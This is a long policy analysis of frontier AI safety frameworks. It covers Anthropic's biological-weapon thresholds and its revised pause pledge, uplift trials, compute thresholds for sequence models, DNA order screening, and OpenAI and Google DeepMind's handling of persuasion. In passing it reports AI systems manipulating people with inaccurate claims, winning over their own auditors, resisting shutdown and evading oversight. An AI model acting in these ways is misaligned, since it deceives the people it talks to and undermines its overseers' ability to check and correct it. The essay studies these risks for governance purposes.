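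The rule makes sense because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If Anthropic puts safeguards on a harmless model, some biologists get unnecessary refusals and the company pays for extra computation, whereas leaving a dangerous model unprotected could lead to a pandemic. The rule also suits the available tests, since a model that fails simple questions is easy to clear, while showing that a model would help a real attacker requires a slow and expensive trial.

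The drawback appears as models improve. In explaining its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Once every leading model is in that zone, the "cannot rule out" standard no longer distinguishes between them, and the safeguards become a standing requirement for release.

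Acting without proof of danger is acceptable for the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic found feasible at reasonable cost. At higher risk levels, the same reasoning could require a company to defend its models against foreign intelligence services or, at OpenAI's Critical level, to halt development. A company facing those demands has a strong reason to want proof first.

### CB-1, CB-2 and Claude Mythos 5

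Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is much like the old ASL-3 threshold, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits CB-1 to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach this threshold.

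CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to making such weapons. This means a well-resourced team using the model could complete the whole project, from design to use, without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, because that threshold requires a model to replace a specialist, not just help a team. A model could halve the time a capable team needs for most of a project and remain below the threshold if the team still needed a leading specialist for one essential judgement.

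There is a good argument for a threshold of this kind. If specialists are the main bottleneck, a model that replaces them greatly increases the number of groups that could succeed. But help short of replacement also raises the risk, because a team that would have given up after two years might finish in one. Anthropic's earlier standard took that into account. In 2025, its threshold above ASL-3 covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, with "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one example. The June finding would have come close to that threshold and might have crossed it.

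The timing makes the judgement harder to trust. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the finding, "to better track the threat model of concern". This doesn't show that the company changed the threshold to clear Mythos 5, since problems with a definition often appear only when a real model comes close to meeting it. But a threshold protects against wishful thinking mainly because a company sets it before knowing the result. Having an outside body approve such changes would remove much of the suspicion.

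Even if the model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would not have had to withhold it. At that level, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

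### The pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another of what it thinks every leading developer should do.

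In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still makes a narrower pledge to delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The pledge lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" refers to the automation of AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger the pledge. Anthropic has also made commitments that apply if it is confident that competitors are following the industry recommendations, and it remains free to pause at any time.

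Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been reached. Governments had not acted as it hoped and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

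In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the new version of Anthropic's policy in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He describes the old text fairly, but in doing so concedes that the pledge was weaker than many readers had believed.

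Two months before version 3.0, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could weaken standards together. If each developer waits for the others to be careful first, none of them has to stop. The old pledge no longer binds Anthropic when a rival is close behind and less cautious, which is when the pledge mattered most.

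Anthropic's own account of the old policy's success strengthens this objection. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards because staff had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. The new policy relies more on public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and a team can miss one and still launch. Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little to reduce the global risk if others carried on. But a pause would still prevent misuse of that company's own model, which matters if the model is better than anything else an attacker could get.

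Anthropic's governance rules give outsiders a limited role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment of a model's risks is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust requests one.

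### What trials with people have found

The ASL-3 and "High" decisions depended mostly on questions, written plans and expert opinion. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether such tests measure how much a model could help amateurs develop a weapon. Trials with people come closer to measuring this, but only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported one by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

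The best evidence so far is a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), which Anthropic supported. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. On the main measure, completing a whole series of laboratory tasks, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

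With so few successes, the trial cannot show that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. The researchers also estimated the effect on a typical single task, where there were more successes. AI appeared to multiply the chance of success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

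Even a modest benefit could matter over a long project. If an attacker had to complete three tasks in a row, each with the same independent uplift, a factor of 1.4 per task would multiply the overall chance of success by about 2.7. At the ends of the interval, the overall factor would be about 0.4 or 18. The trial makes it less likely that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It provides much weaker evidence about a rare, determined person who keeps trying for months, and no direct evidence about trained teams.

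The laboratory trial does suggest that good scores on written tests exaggerate practical help. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial, but the laboratory trial found no effect as clear. The 2025 safeguards were probably stricter than necessary to prevent novices from misusing that year's models. They were still reasonable, because the companies had to decide before the laboratory results existed and the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the possible harm.

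Newer models may be more useful. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that in a later virology uplift trial, people using Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% with the strongest setup. The drop in critical mistakes is worrying because such mistakes were among the main reasons for thinking that the 2025 plans would fail. But these results, like those of the planning trial, are scores and counts of mistakes, and no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models.

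Anthropic considers the laboratory evidence ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. A developer could reduce the delay by keeping a laboratory and trained staff ready and testing each new generation of models on the same harmless tasks. The results would still arrive late, but they would show whether uplift is rising and how well the quick tests predict it.

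### Thresholds without numbers

Few companies state how much risk they will accept. In a project by the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices already in use at the 12 would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

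All 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to take. The graders wanted a probability as well as a severity, and found that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the severity but not the probability. Anthropic's factors of 2.8 and 5 are precise, but they apply to scores on a written plan, and Anthropic is unsure how such scores translate into real-world risk.

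A complete risk tolerance might commit a company to keeping below one in 100,000 the yearly chance that its model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. Nobody could measure that chance directly, and a company could choose assumptions that produce the answer it wants. The figure would still be useful because the company would have to publish each estimate behind it, such as how many people might attempt an attack, how many would get past the safeguards and how much the model would help them. Outside experts could then challenge individual estimates, which they cannot do when a company says only that the remaining risk is acceptable.

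## Thresholds for specialised biological models

The biology thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI apply to general models that anyone can question in plain English. Another kind of model learns from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a string of about 20 kinds of building block. A model that has learned which patterns occur in nature can predict what a change to a sequence would do, or write a new sequence. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins, and Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, works with DNA.

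### Who could misuse a sequence model

A novice would get little from a sequence model, because its output is a string of letters without instructions. The user has to know what to ask for, judge which of many candidates might work, and test them in a laboratory. The likely attacker is therefore a trained team, which the model would help at the design stage. The barrier at that stage is knowing which changes would make a pathogen more dangerous, and even specialists mostly have to learn this by experiment.

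The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* identifies the most immediate danger as chatbots and open biological tools that lower barriers for inexperienced people. It describes pathogen design as the longer-term danger, with the worst possible consequences, but adds that this danger could arise sooner with viruses because their genomes are short.

According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses in August 2026, showing that whole viruses can be designed. The viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. The result came from an expert team with a laboratory, which fits the threat model, and it doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a virus that infects people.

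The difference between skilled and unskilled users may shrink as chatbots learn to operate specialised tools for them. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. The model tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%.

### The 10^23 threshold

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, used training compute as a proxy for risk. Developers had to report to the government if they trained any model with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Reports covered training plans, protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, but developers did not have to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 has only the 10^26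 threshold.

The table compares the 10^23 threshold with the training compute of two versions each of ESM3 and Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale published the figure for the largest ESM3. The others are estimates based on the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data. For Evo 2, a unit is one letter of DNA, and the larger version trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

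| Model | Training operations | Compared with 10^23 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times | Not published |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | At most about 1.5 × 10^22, if it trained on as much data as the largest version | Less than a sixth | Published |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | Published |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 1.0 × 10^23 | Roughly equal | Published |

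Without the separate threshold, the two largest biological models would not have been covered, because ESM3 and Evo 2 used only about 1% and 2% of the computation set by the general threshold. Both would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The order would have given the government notice of the largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. Evo 2 came out a month after the order was revoked, so its developers did not have to report it.

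The count is a poor measure of danger, though. Evo 2 took twice as much computation as ESM3, but that does not show which of them would be more useful to an attacker. The small version of ESM3 is well below the threshold, but it is the one whose weights people can download. The team that designed the 16 viruses used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, whose training took on the order of 10^22 operations. A model well below the threshold can therefore help to design a complete virus.

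The word "mainly" leaves another gap. A company could train a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on biological sequences, and neither rule would cover it. The biological training alone would be 100 times the biological threshold, but most of the data would not be biological and the total would be below 10^26.

Lowering the threshold would cover a lot of harmless research. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a well-funded university group can afford. A threshold ten times lower would apply to projects costing about $14,000. That might be tolerable if the rule required only a one-page notification, but a full safety review could cost more than training the model.

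### Triggers based on training data

An alternative is a data-based trigger, which requires a developer who trains on particularly hazardous data to undergo a review, however small the model. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how accurately they represent human viruses, and the developer can check the training data before training begins.

Some developers already voluntarily exclude certain biological data from training. Arc and its partners excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and listed toxins from the data for the small, open ESM3. Tests on Evo 2 suggest that exclusion makes a model less capable on the missing viruses, but that skilled people who have the weights can restore some of that capability.

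Data that one developer excludes also remains available to everyone else. Public databases have held viral genomes for decades, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Recent proposals therefore concentrate on the small share of data that would give a model the most dangerous capabilities, especially new experimental results that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour. In 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, and only vetted users could access the few most hazardous datasets, under controlled conditions.

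A research team led by Microsoft tried something similar in 2025. After finding that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that companies use to screen DNA orders, it placed its most sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that vets people who ask for access. The British government is deciding whether to intervene at an earlier stage, in partnerships between AI companies and institutions that hold large genome datasets, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

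Deleting hazardous data from training sets mainly harms medicine, because vaccine researchers need the same data. A model trained without data on human viruses is of little use for predicting how one will evolve. Vetted access is therefore better than deletion, provided that vetting takes days instead of months. The main difficulty is deciding which data are hazardous, since a public list detailed enough to guide developers would also point attackers to the most useful material.

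### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer harms nobody until someone turns it into physical material. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

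Many large suppliers have voluntarily screened nucleic acid synthesis orders since the late 2000s. Jason Gammack, an industry executive, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without disclosing it, but that cannot be assumed.

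*United States.* Biden's 2023 order also led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which made screening by the supplier a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote more than 400 days later to ask whether one existed.

The White House finally issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also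 report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A bipartisan Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require screening across the whole market, and the House has a similar bill.

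*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) collects reactions from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules leave existing benchtop machines in use, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

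The United Kingdom's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. *Britain's biological security strategy*, a King's College London paper on the government's July 2026 progress report, still describes it as voluntary. In August, ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to check customers and report suspicious requests.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027. The Act would be broader than the American policy because it would apply regardless of who funds the research.

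American rules can also affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30–40% of worldwide purchases, and argue that a requirement for everyone selling to American customers could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. Such a requirement would need a law like S. 3741, because the present policy affects only suppliers that want federally funded customers.

### Whether screening reduces the need for review

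There is a good case for putting most of the effort into screening synthesis orders. Screening works regardless of which model the attacker used, if any. It affects a few hundred companies, whereas anyone with a modest budget can train a small sequence model. For legitimate customers, it usually means only a short delay.

Screening raises the share of the damage that people can still avert after a model's release, which was *r* in the formula for when a review is worth its cost. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets from Sentinel Bio, which works on DNA security. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop it 72% of the time. In the earlier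 example of a $2 million review and a possible $10 billion loss, a review stops being worthwhile once *r* passes 60%, so on those figures good screening could replace it.

However, attackers don't choose suppliers at random. With three independent attempts, the chance of being stopped every time falls to 37%, and the review is worth its cost again. This is why Sentinel also calls for keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers are weak. The reporting duty in the American policy matters for the same reason, since a refused order can lead to an investigation before the next attempt. The size of the loss matters even more. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the same review pays for itself even when screening stops 99% of attempts.

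The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the model does not affect how well screening works. This is roughly true of a chatbot that helps someone follow known methods, because the resulting order would contain a known sequence. But a sequence model can produce designs that look unlike anything in the screening database, so it may weaken the check as well as create the risk. Screening is therefore a weaker reason to relax review for specialised design tools than for chatbots.

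For sequence models, a review may be most useful for fixing gaps in screening. The Microsoft-led team found its gap using only computer tests and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. Before releasing a powerful design model, a developer could similarly let screening companies check whether they recognise its output. The check would take weeks, and most models would pass with no restriction on their use.

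Publishing a model's weights makes screening more important, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if screening turns out to have a gap. People with copies can also retrain it on data that the developer left out. Screening becomes the main remaining control, and it has to keep working against misuse of the model for as long as anyone has a copy. NIST's duties under the new American policy depend on the funding available each year.

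Open release lets university laboratories inspect and adapt models they could not afford to train, and most sequence models pose too little risk to justify giving up that benefit. The case for compulsory review is strongest when a developer has trained a model on the most hazardous data and plans to publish the weights, regardless of how much computation the training used. A lighter check is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers if DNA suppliers reliably screen orders, which the law does not yet require most of them to do.

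## Persuasion in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind judged the risk of persuasion in opposite ways. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks that can hold back a model. In September, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation". Much depends on the company whose model writes a persuasive message, because there is no equivalent of the DNA supplier who can refuse a dangerous order before anyone makes the material.

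### What each company decided

Persuasion was one of the risks that OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, rated before and after safeguards. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework deals with persuasion in one paragraph. OpenAI argues that many persuasion problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion does not fit the criteria of a framework reserved for severe harm. It doesn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It also leaves persuasion off its secondary list of research categories, so it makes no promise there to develop a threat model or better tests.

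OpenAI handles persuasion risk without a threshold that stops a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures: the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. The company also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

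Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He reports that he had OpenAI's own o3 model assess the argument and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's answer doesn't settle the question, but the recommendation was sensible because it would have committed OpenAI to work on measurement without letting an immature test block a product.

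Google DeepMind announced its new threshold, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level" (Google DeepMind, 2025), in the third version of its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also specifies that the change must come about over the course of interactions with the model, and that it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

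If a model reaches the level, Google may release it only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. That body bases its decision on a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Google recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It advises against costlier security because the harm would develop more slowly than in other domains and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

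Google labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier seems well suited to manipulation, but Google applied it only to weapons of mass destruction and to models that might evade oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, objects that Google does not say who can block a release or when outside experts would take part.

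OpenAI has since partly reversed this change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, again lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a risk category. The framework defines three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

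In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) links the decision to Astra's cyber capabilities, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the old text dates from 2023. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December, so the 2025 decision on persuasion still stood.

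OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October. One of its five central values is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should treat questions objectively but may adopt a viewpoint if a user or developer explicitly asks for one. When a developer asks for a one-sided case, the app's users may not know they are getting one. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

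### From one conversation to a severe harm

In the threat model, an AI system can change somebody's mind in a conversation, and a political campaign, a foreign government or a fraudster uses it to do the same with a great many people. The harm becomes severe if enough of them then act differently where their actions matter, for instance by voting for another candidate, withdrawing their savings from a sound bank or refusing a vaccine during an epidemic. Persuading only a few people, such as officials in a crisis, could be enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also mention that an AI system with aims of its own could win over the people who audit it.

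AI changes persuasion most by lowering the cost of repetition. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation took 14 minutes. At £12 an hour, a person would cost £2.80 per conversation, or £2.8 million for a million conversations. A model that wrote six replies of 294 words each, the average length in those experiments, would produce about 1,800 words per conversation. At a hypothetical $20 per million words, a million conversations would cost about $35,000. Finding a million people willing to talk would cost extra in both cases.

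Changing someone's mind is not a harm in itself. Persuasion by argument gives people reasons and evidence they can weigh, while manipulation gets around their judgement, for example with false claims, invented urgency or a concealed interest in the outcome. The boundary is blurred, since a speaker can mislead with true statements by leaving out relevant facts.

OpenAI and Google may have disagreed less than it seems. OpenAI removed a category called "persuasion", a word that also covers honest campaigning, while Google added a category for manipulation that causes severe harm.

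### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model told to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. Models given the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.34 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

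The team then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the models more persuasive. Post-training here means the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply: open models | 2.32 |
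| The same method: leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many warnings about AI propaganda concern messages tailored to the individual. Psychological techniques also did worse than expected. Appeals to the listener's moral values, for instance, worked less well than the plain instruction. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence.

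The researchers had 466,769 of these claims checked and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This weakens the distinction between argument and manipulation, because the conversations were full of evidence and looked like argument, but more of the evidence was wrong and few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes.

The second model in the table learned from earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7.5 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4o and less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. A proxy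 threshold based on computation would not cover it, and no developer can monitor a copy that runs on somebody's laptop.

The 2026 experiments compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, each had about eight hours of paid preparation, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

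| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Most of the AI's lead seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

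In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. An earlier version of the preprint reported nearly three times. This result matters more than another shift in opinion because people gave money. But only 18 canvassers took part, all by text chat, and canvassers might do much better face to face. The donations also went to a cause that few people oppose.

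Unlike the previous two sets of experiments, a study by Google DeepMind (2026) was designed to test manipulation. The researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had no AI, and the other two talked to a model under what the company calls "non-explicit" or "explicit" steering. Afterwards, they measured attitudes again and observed behaviour.

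Google measures efficacy (how far a model succeeds in changing people) separately from propensity (how readily it resorts to manipulation). Efficacy matters most for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster will tell the model to manipulate, while propensity matters more to someone who only wanted advice. Google connects this research to its capability level, but does not state in the framework what result would show that a model had reached it.

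### OpenAI's five tests applied to persuasion

Persuasion meets the plausibility criterion because each step from a conversation to a swayed election or a bank run is believable, and the experiments directly support the first step.

Persuasion is also fairly measurable. Researchers can test it on tens of thousands of people, whereas the best laboratory trial of biological uplift had 153 novices. It is less clear how a shift of a few points on an opinion scale relates to the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent. This is part of the reason OpenAI preferred monitoring in 2026. Many accounts acting together reveal an influence operation, but tests before release cover only single conversations, where propaganda can look just like help with a school debate. Google still thinks the tests are worth running.

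OpenAI and Google differ most clearly on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as mass casualties or economic damage, which a stolen election does not directly cause. OpenAI's 2026 legal framework uses California's much lower threshold, but that threshold applies to a single incident, which does not fit a campaign spread over months well. Google also requires severe harm, but its definition gives no figure, so it can choose to count damage to political institutions.

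Persuasion should pass the "net new" test even though propaganda is old, because the test also covers scale and cost. In 2021, a small group could not have held a million individual conversations for the price of a car.

The fifth test, which requires harm to be immediate or beyond remedy, is the hardest for persuasion to pass, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Google largely agrees, citing the slower harm and society's defences, but it uses these points to decide how much security a model needs, while OpenAI makes the test a condition for tracking a risk at all. Google's approach is better, because a slow harm may justify weaker safeguards without justifying no threshold at all. Some results of persuasion are also permanent in practice, since an election normally stands even if voters later learn that someone misled them.

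### Why a threshold is hard to set

Small effects on individuals can add up to a large effect on a population. Suppose a campaign uses AI to talk to one million voters in an electorate of ten million, and 2% of them switch to its candidate from the main rival. That moves 20,000 votes and changes the margin by 40,000, or 0.4 percentage points. This would change the result only in a very close election, and no individual voter could show an injury. Air pollution is similarly hard to trace to individual injuries, so environmental regulators limit emissions according to the expected effect on a whole population, without having to identify a victim. A threshold for persuasion could likewise combine the average effect with the number of people reached.

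People also disagree about what counts as harm. One party may see manipulation in a message that another considers ordinary campaigning, and few people would want an AI company to decide which opinions are dangerous. A developer can avoid some of this disagreement by focusing on outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as fraud or lies about the date of an election. It can also judge how a campaign persuades people, for example by the share of its claims that are false, and apply the same standard to every side. These criteria would still leave out a huge one-sided campaign of true statements, and there is no neutral way to include it.

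Changes in opinion measured minutes after a conversation may not last. When the 2025 team contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the effect on votes in the example faded at the same rate, the change in the margin would fall from 0.4 points to about 0.16. During that month, people can hear the other side, and a campaign can talk to them again. To influence a bank transfer or a vote, the effect only needs to last until the person acts.

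The strongest reason for doubt is that participants in the experiments were paid to stay and read, while most voters ignore political messages from strangers. This probably limits outside campaigns a good deal, but it is less reassuring about the chatbots people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 preprint that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A slant in a popular chatbot would reach the audience it already has. The developer itself could introduce that slant, and a threshold that the developer administers offers little protection against this.

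### What a measurable threshold would have to state

Google's wording leaves open most of what a tester would need to know. A usable threshold would have to fix at least six things:

- the setting, such as voting or personal savings
- the comparison, for example a trained professional or an ordinary web search
- the behaviour that counts, and how long the effect must last
- the means, including how many false claims the model makes
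- the number of people the model is likely to reach
- the version under test, which should include tuning for persuasion.

The last item matters because an addition that took few resources raised the small model's effect by half. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection is strong in the case of persuasion.

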